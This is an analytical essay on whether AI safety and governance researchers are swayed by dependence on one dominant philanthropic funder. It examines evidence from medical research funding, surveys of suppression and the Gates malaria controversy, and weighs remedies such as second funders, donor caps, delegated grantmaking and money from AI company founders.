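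Dependence may also change what people believe. *What just happened?*, an essay on AI alignment research, argues that researchers' openness to other approaches often has an emotional limit, because they want to stay in networks that offer power, money and ideological security. Such a researcher would answer questions honestly and carry on as before after getting tenure, and so would count as a sincere believer by the tests in the table.

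### Two readings of one silence

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused many people in AI safety of lying about what they wanted. The two had discussed a halt to progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) with researchers, investors and politicians. They wrote that too many people thought a halt would be best but was politically impossible, and that asking for one would make officials take their other proposals less seriously. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people therefore campaigned for something milder and kept quiet about the halt.

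The main example was responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before it has adequate safeguards. Many people in AI safety praised these policies far more loudly than they called for a halt. Leahy and Alfour said that, as a result, outsiders kept telling them that most of the community disagreed with them. They took "the community" to mean people who were "Open Philanthropy adjacent." They wanted Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center to announce that a sane world would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance everyone would die.

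One reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy, or in the companies' safety teams, believed that statement. If they did not, their silence needed no explanation, and this standard would treat honest disagreement as secret dishonesty. Another compared the people accused to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 but campaigns for $15 because it could pass, which is honest as long as the person does not misrepresent the preference for $20. In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour wrote that he was disappointed by readers who told him that omissions are not lies.

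Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, was one of two prominent people who soon made their positions clear. Leahy and Alfour had called him the "loudest silence," but a commenter pointed out that he had published his views that same day. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause could reduce the risk significantly if the world were united behind it. But the world was not united, and he thought a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects.

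The other was Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10% to 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly the current path. He was not campaigning for a pause, because he expected only a partial one, covering some countries but not others, or large training runs but not better algorithms, and he was unsure whether that would help. He recognized that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition.

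The accusation was partly right, since at least two influential people favored a pause in principle while promoting something milder. But Karnofsky worked for the funder, so fear of losing a grant is a poor explanation for his earlier reticence. Leahy and Alfour blamed a desire for influence over companies and politicians, and did not mention grants. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through the marriage had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is another possible motive. One reader asked how much this had affected his preference for scaling policies, but the essay did not contain enough information to answer.

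Luke Muehlhauser later responded to a similar suspicion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that people in effective altruism called the danger hard to predict largely because of what they could say in polite company. Muehlhauser wrote that his independent view since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies, and that social pressure explained less of the difference. He became more agnostic when he also gave weight to other people's opinions and to historical comparisons.

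This is a specific and plausible account of honest disagreement, although Muehlhauser could speak only for himself. It can be partly checked by comparing what people say in public and in private. People who hedge because they are uncertain should do so in both settings, so sounding more alarmed in private would suggest that someone is hiding their beliefs.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, offers a little evidence. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and thought the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. But one of those views was that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, so at least some of the less visible dissenters may have been less worried about a takeover than the field's public image suggests. Leahy and Alfour, by contrast, described people who were more worried than they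 admitted.

Alfour renewed the complaint in 2026 in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, urging AI policy organizations to make sure their staff mention extinction when meeting politicians. He wrote that people in the community usually nodded along with his plan and then told him about their own pet idea. They may have been avoiding an awkward subject, but people who sincerely preferred another plan would respond the same way.

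### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best measurement of how much money changes what researchers study comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. The NIH lets scientists propose almost any topic within its broad mission, but also reserves money for calls on particular subjects, often ones where it has few active grants. Myers used data on which scientists answered these calls to estimate how much extra money would make up for working on a less familiar topic.

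This required a measure of how close each call was to a scientist's earlier papers. The algorithm Myers used adds up the topics that two documents share. Each shared topic contributes:

λ₁ × λ₂ / f

Here λ₁ and λ₂ reflect how heavily each document uses the topic, and f is how common the topic is overall. Suppose two documents share two topics and use both equally heavily. If one topic appears in 1 of every 100 papers and the other in 1 of every 10,000, the rarer one adds 100 times as much to the score. Myers's model also accounted for how many competitors each scientist would expect.

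Moving a scientist by one standard deviation on this measure took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the cost as an extra $1 million a year, which implies original funding of about $330,000 a year. If a second move of the same size also took a fourfold increase, the two together would take 16 times the original funding.

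One standard deviation is not a large change. Myers illustrates this with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The closer project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and the more distant one would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) summarizes the finding by saying that researchers generally like to stay in their own area.

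At these prices, a funder could not afford to redirect many established scientists. Governance researchers are probably easier to move, partly because they may have few other places to apply if they ignore the main funder's priorities. An NIH scientist who ignored a call could still apply for money with their own idea. Changing subject also takes less equipment in governance research. A policy analyst mostly needs time to read and meet people, while a single piece of equipment in a biomedical lab routinely costs over $100,000.

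A funder can also change a field by influencing who enters it, without changing anyone's mind. Myers studied scientists who had already published, but newcomers have no earlier topic to give up, so fellowships and training programs could be a much cheaper way to steer a field than grants to its senior members. Myers cites studies in which scientists from neighboring fields moved into a field after retractions or a researcher's early death removed a barrier, such as competition or a gatekeeper. A study that followed only people already in the field would miss those the gatekeeper had kept out.

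Some of the predictions in the table are less useful because it is hard for researchers to switch topics. A researcher who took up export controls to please a funder may have become an expert after five years and keep working on them long after the funder has gone, which would look like sincerity. Using targeted grants to steer research may still be worthwhile, because Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the grants.

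### How often funders suppress findings

Other researchers have asked scientists whether funders interfered. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, selected 208 published trials of programs to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. Researchers from 104 trials replied, and 98 of them answered questions about seven kinds of interference, such as pressure to delay publication, alter conclusions or leave out unwelcome findings. Eighteen reported at least one kind. Nine said a funder had been reluctant to publish results it considered unfavorable, which was the most common complaint.

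Half the authors did not reply, so the true share could be anywhere between these two extremes:

18 / 208 ≈ 9% and (18 + 104) / 208 ≈ 59%

The sample also excludes any trial that a funder completely suppressed. Each author described only one trial. If the risk is 18% per trial and the trials are independent, a researcher who runs three has a 1 − 0.82³ ≈ 45% chance of at least one such experience.

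Earlier surveys asked about longer periods. In one, 21% of Australian public health researchers said a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in five and a half years. In a survey of Canadian government scientists, 24% said that in the previous five years someone had asked them to exclude findings from their reports. Among Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, 34% of those in government and 30% of those in industry reported suppression, mostly of internal communications and media work, compared with 5% of those at universities.

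No author in the McCrabb survey reported interference by a philanthropic funder. This is mildly reassuring about charities, but the survey covered few philanthropic trials. Its percentages imply that industry, philanthropy and mixed sources together paid for only about 30 of the 98 trials. If ten of those were philanthropic and charities interfered in 26% of trials, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of seeing no reports. No author reported interference by industry either. According to Ross's *Government funders 'suppressing health research'*, this surprised McCrabb, who thought researchers with industry money might have experienced kinds of suppression that her team had not asked about.

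These surveys apply only partly to AI governance. A health trial produces a result that may embarrass its funder, especially if the funder also runs such programs or advises on policy. Most governance papers analyze a risk or argue for a policy, so they have no single result to suppress. The closest equivalent would be a grantee evaluating a policy or organization that Coefficient Giving also supports. The surveys also miss self-censorship, because a researcher who drops an awkward finding before the funder sees it could truthfully report that nobody interfered.

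### The malaria "cartel"

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization, complained in a memo to his boss about the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research. According to *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008), Kochi wrote that many of the world's leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked. He said each had an interest in protecting the others' work, so it was becoming hard to get an independent review of a research proposal.

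If two laboratories depend on the same program, each has a reason to review the other's work kindly, even if the foundation threatens no one. Kochi also objected that the foundation made its decisions in a closed internal process and that it wanted its favored research turned into policy.

Kochi's example was a treatment that gave babies an older malaria drug when they came for their vaccinations. In early studies it cut malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected a child for only a month, the drug could occasionally cause fatal reactions, and resistance to it was growing. Kochi said that when WHO scientists raised doubts, the foundation and the scientists it supported responded with "intense and aggressive opposition."

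Tadataka Yamada, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health program, said the foundation did not second-guess scientists or hold them captive, and that it encouraged a lot of external review. He did not know the details of the dispute over infants, but said researchers often disagree about what their findings mean for policy. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo was one department's view and that the committees that set WHO policy included people without Gates funding.

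Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, agreed with Kochi and said Gates-funded policy groups suffered from groupthink. But he believed scientists feared the foundation's head of malaria, Regina Rabinovich, more than the foundation itself. Yamada called his description of her unfair and said she was a very knowledgeable leader who was entitled to her opinions. If Attaran was right, replacing a program officer could do as much for open debate as changing funders.

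Kochi had other reasons to object. According to a news report republished by IDDO, an infectious disease data group, he considered the foundation's goal of eradicating malaria counterproductive and put more faith in existing tools such as bed nets, medicines and DDT. The foundation had also given $105 million to an institute that would do some of the WHO's core work, which made it a rival to his agency. But Kochi knew that offending donors could damage his career. McNeil reported that he had lost an earlier post, running the WHO's tuberculosis work, partly because he had offended donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation.

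Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* described the memo as a rare attack on the foundation. Critics may have been rare because scientists were afraid, or because most of them were happy with the money and agreed with how the foundation spent it.

Malaria research topics changed after the Gateses called for eradication in 2007. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, the foundation put new emphasis on vaccines that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. Scientists may have followed the foundation's wishes, but some may always have wanted to do this work and could now afford it.

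The similarities to AI governance are strong. The foundation entered a neglected field, where global spending had been as little as $84 million a year in the late 1990s, and put in about $1.2 billion from 2000 onward. It also had opinions about policy, as Coefficient Giving's staff do. But malaria researchers can count cases, so Kochi and his opponents could argue over the same trial results. Nobody can run a trial of a policy for preventing an AI catastrophe. Governance researchers must therefore rely more on one another's judgment, so a shared funder could do more damage to independent review there than in malaria research.

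### Tests for AI governance

Nobody appears to have published a test that separates dependence from honest agreement among AI governance researchers. The 17 interviews come closest, but the interviewers did not compare each person's private and public statements. Three studies would be feasible.

An investigator could use grant records to find researchers who switched funders, then score how closely their papers from before and after the switch match the old funder's published priorities. The investigator would also need a comparison group whose funding stayed the same, because the whole field's interests change over time. If the average score fell from 60 to 45 among those who switched and from 60 to 55 among those who did not, the change of funder would account for 10 points of the 15-point drop.

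Some of those ten points may simply reflect what the new grant pays for. Activities that no grant covers, such as posting criticism on a personal blog or signing open letters, would be a better test for fear. The sample should also include people who left the field, since those who disagreed most with the old funder may have left first.

FTX's collapse in 2022 and Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 are possible natural experiments. FTX's collapse is the better test because it was unrelated to what grantees were studying. If dependence matters, researchers who lost FTX money and then needed Open Philanthropy's should have moved closer to its priorities than similar researchers with secure jobs. Good Ventures chose which areas to leave, so its former grantees would probably have changed topics even if fear had never influenced their work. The departure of a senior grantmaker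 could be a third case, and an investigator could check whether people from neighboring fields then start to receive grants.

**A survey with protected answers.** A promise of anonymity may not reassure people in a field this small, but a coin can protect them. Each person privately tosses one before answering a question such as "In the past two years, have you dropped a project or softened a conclusion because of how a funder might react?" Anyone who gets heads says yes regardless, and anyone who gets tails tells the truth. A yes therefore reveals nothing certain about the person who gave it. If p is the share who really held back, the share of yes answers will be 0.5 + 0.5p on average. If 60% say yes, then:

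p = (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 20%

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 250 respondents, about half of the September 2025 headcount, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with about 5 if people answered a direct question honestly. The survey would therefore show whether holding back was common or rare, but not much more.

The same survey could test Leahy and Alfour's claim by asking whether respondents would stop AI development if they could. If far more of them support a halt in the survey than in their public statements, that would support the claim. A further question would still be needed to find out whether they were protecting grants, access to officials or friendships. Someone not funded by Coefficient Giving should run the survey, or the people most worried about the funder may not reply.

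Readers who do not know who wrote or funded each paper could judge whether it supports a policy the funder favors. Suppose 70% of papers by funded authors do, compared with 40% of those by unfunded authors working on the same subject in the same years. The funder could have produced this gap by choosing people who already agreed with it.

The funded authors' earlier work would help to distinguish dependence from honest agreement. If 65% of their papers supported the policy before their first grant, and the unfunded authors' share was 40% then as well, 25 points of the 30-point gap existed before the funding. The other five might be due to the grants. This comparison is still imperfect, because some authors may have adjusted their papers in the hope of winning a first grant. Applicants whom the funder narrowly rejected would make a better comparison group, but outsiders generally cannot identify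 them.

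## What would make researchers less dependent on one funder?

A researcher depends less on a funder if someone else would pay for the same work, if losing the grant would do less harm, or if disagreeing with the funder is unlikely to affect its decision. Funders and grantees have already tried several remedies. The most encouraging result came in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz gave money through a process run by people outside Coefficient Giving, and some of it went to an organization whose head had been one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics.

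### A second large funder

Jack Lewars would rather have two organizations the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big. He thinks people in separate organizations are more likely to correct one another's mistakes than the same people in one office. A group that one funder narrowly rejects could get its money from the other. He also doubts that one organization could handle all the money that is coming, because he is skeptical that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year.

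A second funder can give a researcher a better alternative to their current job. In the earlier example, a researcher with a job worth 100 and an alternative worth 80 would move up to four steps from their preferred topic to keep the job. If a second funder would pay for nearly the same work, the alternative might be worth 95, and the researcher would move at most one step. Doubling the existing funder's budget would not improve the alternative. On the 2026 estimates, another $1 billion from Coefficient Giving would raise the concentration index from about 3,300 to 5,100, while $1 billion from a new, independent funder would lower it to about 2,600.

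Lewars also listed objections to his own proposal, including that senior grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them away from Coefficient Giving and end up with the same opinions. He replied that there are plenty of capable people outside effective altruism, and that about 260,000 aid workers had recently lost their jobs. That answer suits global health better than AI governance, but Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, saw a similar opportunity in Washington in 2025, when many civil servants and political staff were looking for work.

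Lewars accepted that new grantmakers would probably make worse decisions at first, and that two funders might unknowingly pay for the same budget. The objection he found most worrying was the unilateralist's curse. If any funder can act alone, a harmful project needs only one backer, and having more funders makes it more likely that one will be far too optimistic about the project.

Suppose funders judge projects independently, and each mistakes a harmful project for a good one 10% of the time and backs a good project 50% of the time.

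| Who must agree | Chance a harmful project gets money | Chance a good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 10% | 50% |
| Any one of five funders | 41% | 97% |
| At least two of five | 8% | 81% |
| At least three of five | 1% | 50% |

Five funders who act alone support nearly twice as many good projects as a single funder, but about four times as many harmful ones. If every project needs two backers, the five support more good projects and fewer harmful ones than a single funder. This advantage disappears if they copy one another.

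Lewars replied that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, and that a few who consulted each other would hardly be acting alone. He added that a single dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Funders could keep most of the benefit by forming their own opinions before consulting each other, and by requiring a second funder only for work that might backfire, such as lobbying.

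Finding a second funder is the harder problem. Lewars thought the only donors who could match Good Ventures' resources were the co-founders of the AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. All of their money comes from the companies that governance researchers study.

### Limits on one donor's share

An institute can also limit how much it takes from any one donor, as many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to do, but this slows its growth. An institute that could raise $3 million from Good Ventures and $1 million elsewhere would have a budget of $4 million without a limit. If it took no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures, it would have $2 million, and if it took no more than a quarter, about $1.33 million.

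Limits like these make other donors' money more valuable. Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It said this was partly because an outside gift can let a grantee accept more from Good Ventures.

Jaan Tallinn has encouraged grantees to find other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes pledges to match outside donations at a fixed rate, such as a dollar for a dollar, up to a limit, partly to make grantees more independent. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in 2025 took this form, including $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000. GovAI therefore had to find other donors to collect most of its award. Matching reduces dependence on Coefficient Giving only if the matched donations come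 from somebody else, and some donors would have given the money anyway.

METR, which tests AI models, says its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It does not name Coefficient Giving as a donor, but says it has many donors besides those it names. METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones.

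The rule used to be looser: an earlier appeal, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, said METR was open to gifts from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR has now given up these gifts, though this source of money is about to grow enormously. The appeal also said that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because it competes for staff with companies whose pay was rising steeply.

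METR still needs the AI companies' cooperation. They let it use their models free of charge, and no law requires them to let it test unreleased ones, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out. METR could therefore lose its access if it published a harsh report. Most policy researchers can work without such access, so a varied list of donors would do more for their independence than for METR's.

When one organization avoids the dominant funder's money, it can also make others more dependent on that funder. Oliver Habryka observed in 2024 that METR and the Alignment Research Center had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to prevent conflicts of interest, and had taken a very large share of what other donors gave. Suppose a field gets $70 million from the dominant funder and $30 million from other donors. If organizations that refuse the dominant funder's money take $12 million of the $30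 million, the rest of the field gets 70/88 ≈ 80% of its money from the dominant funder instead of 70%.

Habryka gave no figures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants fit his argument, since Tallinn offered METR up to $2.2 million and GovAI only $826,000. But Pew and Packard might never have supported a small governance institute, so METR did not take all of its money from other groups in the field.

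### Letting other people choose the grants

A donor can also make researchers less dependent by giving several people the power to recommend grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how valuable each additional amount of money would be to each applicant. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much money to entrust to each evaluator. Software combined these estimates into a list of grants, which he could then adjust.

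Separate tracks of evaluators give an applicant several chances at funding. The six evaluators on the main track recommended nothing for GovAI, but three others on a track for projects concerned with fairness recommended $318,000. Most of the rest of GovAI's funding came from a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's estimates. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, got $34,000 from the main track and $538,000 from three evaluators on a track concerned with freedom.

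In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to the fund. Its list apparently gives Tallinn's share of each joint grant first and Moskovitz's second. If so, Moskovitz gave about $3 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organization, which had previously been unable to get money from Open Philanthropy. He also gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI.

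These grants are good evidence that public criticism does not permanently rule out funding from Moskovitz. They are weaker evidence that the procedure was responsible for them, because Moskovitz may have changed his mind since 2024. Still, a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down now has another way to seek funding from the same donor.

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) offered a similar system to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors can choose grants themselves or let evaluators choose for them. Suppose one evaluator controls $3 million and wants an institute to receive $100,000, while another controls $1 million and wants it to receive $160,000. They split the $100,000 they both support in proportion to their budgets, so the first evaluator pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second also pays the remaining $60,000.

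The institute receives as much as its strongest supporter wanted, and nobody can veto the grant. That helps researchers with unpopular ideas, but it also exposes the platform to the unilateralist's curse, in which one supporter who misjudges a harmful project can get it funded even if everyone else objects.

The system costs donors an extra 5%, of which evaluators receive 2% and the platform 3%. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, so evaluators have a financial reason to recommend grants that donors will like. New evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation, then 20 to 30 hours for each quarterly round.

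The supply of evaluators is also limited. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz both evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025 and signed up for Lightcone Commons' first round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had taken part in SFF's process four times. Some evaluators work for organizations that need grants, such as Epoch AI. An applicant who has offended this small group could get fewer independent opinions from several funding rounds than the number of rounds suggests.

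### Written criteria and scores

Green-Lowe proposed a different reform after several funders rejected the Center for AI Policy. He wanted funders to publish their criteria and score every application against them, as he had done for five years while helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be measured by counting, and the organizers published the results. Under his proposal, AI funders could still overrule a score if they explained why.

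Scores would make some kinds of retaliation easier to see. A critic who gets an ordinary refusal letter can only guess at the funder's reasons, but one whose proposal scored 28 out of 30 could ask why the funder chose a proposal that scored 20 instead.

In reply to Green-Lowe, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. Green-Lowe responded with published examples from other foundations. The manager also said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, so no one set of criteria would represent them all. Another grantmaker replied that they had once hoped to estimate how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think this was too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgment.

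One grantmaker worried that applicants would game any target, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well as their number.

Open Philanthropy had published a list of criteria that included an applicant's track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but it applied them "holistically" and sent Green-Lowe no scores. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average met a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. But the fund had no list of what earned points.

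Scoring probably suits housing better than governance research, because apartments are easy to count and a report's effect on policy may take years to appear. A funder could also hide a disagreement behind a low score for "strategic judgment" as easily as behind a rejection letter. And if the dominant funder published a detailed scoring system, researchers would have a strong reason to design their projects around it. Short written reasons for each refusal would avoid that problem and still tell applicants more than they usually learn now.

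Green-Lowe estimated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, at least $600,000 a year, would pay for a couple of full-time staff to design and explain the scoring. Coefficient Giving can afford that, but smaller funders with part-time staff would find it harder.

### Protecting individual researchers

An institute with several donors may still dismiss an analyst who annoys one of them. Tenure is the strongest protection against this, but it is expensive. If a tenured post costs $200,000 a year and an endowment can safely pay out 4% annually, each post needs a $5 million endowment. Twenty posts would cost $100 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to give for AI safety in 2026.

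The same $5 million could pay 25 researchers for one year or five researchers for five years. Funders who expect AI to transform the world within a decade will therefore find it hard to justify endowing posts, even if they value independent research.

Financial reserves are a cheaper form of protection. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, but its savings allowed it to keep working and spend $2.9 million in 2024. An institute with two years of expenses saved can disagree with a donor and still pay next month's salaries.

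A funder could also guarantee a final payment to any researcher whose grant it declines to renew. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of losing a year's pay of $100,000 was enough to stop a researcher from publishing a criticism. If the funder guaranteed nine months' pay, the researcher would risk only $25,000 and would publish. If the funder declined one renewal in five, the guarantee would cost an average of 0.2 × $75,000 = $15,000 per researcher up for renewal.

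Public money can make researchers who get it less dependent on one funder. METR has received support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. But government grants are not always independent of the main philanthropic funder. The US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety program, for example, was a partnership with Open Philanthropy.

Some institutes promise to protect their researchers' conclusions. According to Longterm Wiki, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy names its funders and says it keeps editorial control of its work. Editorial control protects an author from a donor who wants to change a report, but the donor can still decline to fund the next one.

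A funder could put in writing that criticism will not count against an applicant. *Democratising Risk* drew such an assurance from a grantmaker, but only in a forum comment after publication. The main difficulty is checking that a funder keeps this promise, because it can nearly always find another reason to refuse a grant. An outside auditor could read the investigators' private notes on critics' applications and report whether the criticism influenced the decisions. That would be more informative than rejection rates, which are hard to interpret in such a small field.

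### Money from the AI companies

People who became rich by building AI could do the most to give researchers other sources of funding. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, its founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion, the Associated Press reported. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

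Even a small share of the founders' gifts would greatly increase the field's funding. If they spread the gifts over 20 years and put 5% toward AI safety, they would give it $280 million a year, more than the OpenAI Foundation is likely to spend on AI resilience in 2026.

Little of the new money has visibly reached governance research so far. The OpenAI Foundation says its resilience program supports "practical technical solutions," which may leave out much policy work. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described the foundation's largest recent announcement, more than $125 million for medical and biological datasets. In October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) listed 163 community groups, arts organizations and local news outlets that would share $50 million. The foundation also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million program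 to improve city services with AI.

Traditional foundations are not filling the gap either. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million in grants for community-led projects on education, work and culture. Efforts to shape AI governance qualify, but a research institute would probably have to find a community partner.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants to governance groups are much smaller but easier to identify. They include $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and about $1.6 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab. This money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who both supported the field long before the current boom.

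A critic argued on the effective altruism movement's forum in 2026 that AI wealth could make the field less independent, even if nobody intended it to. The movement encouraged people to work at AI companies, and some became rich there. They now give through advisers from the same community, partly to organizations that oversee their employers. Even if no donor asks for a favorable report, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's plans will appeal to more of these donors than groups that want to stop the company.

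The critic compared this to a drug company that pays the institute evaluating its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drug may work, but the institute would find it harder to report that a drug didn't work. In AI, the donor's wealth adds a further problem. If a think tank persuades lawmakers to restrict Anthropic and the company's shares fall by 10%, the founders' pledge shrinks by $11.2 billion, and the think tank's own grant may shrink too.

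There are good counterarguments. Anthropic has thousands of employees with different opinions, and some may support its opponents. Donors who sell their shares lose their financial interest in the company's success. Government funding is also growing. The existing donors Moskovitz and Tallinn have a conflict of interest too, since both invested in Anthropic, but that has not prevented criticism. For example, SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices and whose main funder is Tallinn, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though it still ranked the company first.

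Competition between the companies may also help. A researcher who has offended Anthropic's founders could apply to the OpenAI Foundation, and vice versa. But neither offers much protection to a researcher who wants a law restricting the whole industry, because it would reduce the wealth of both. Good Ventures could become a more valuable alternative for that researcher, despite Moskovitz's own stake in Anthropic.

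Donors can put some distance between themselves and grantees by giving through a fund that others manage, but the arrangement has to last. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors provided more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Meridian Institute, which initially managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

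The forum critic predicted that, if the argument is right, Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The critic will admit being wrong if most of the money instead comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.
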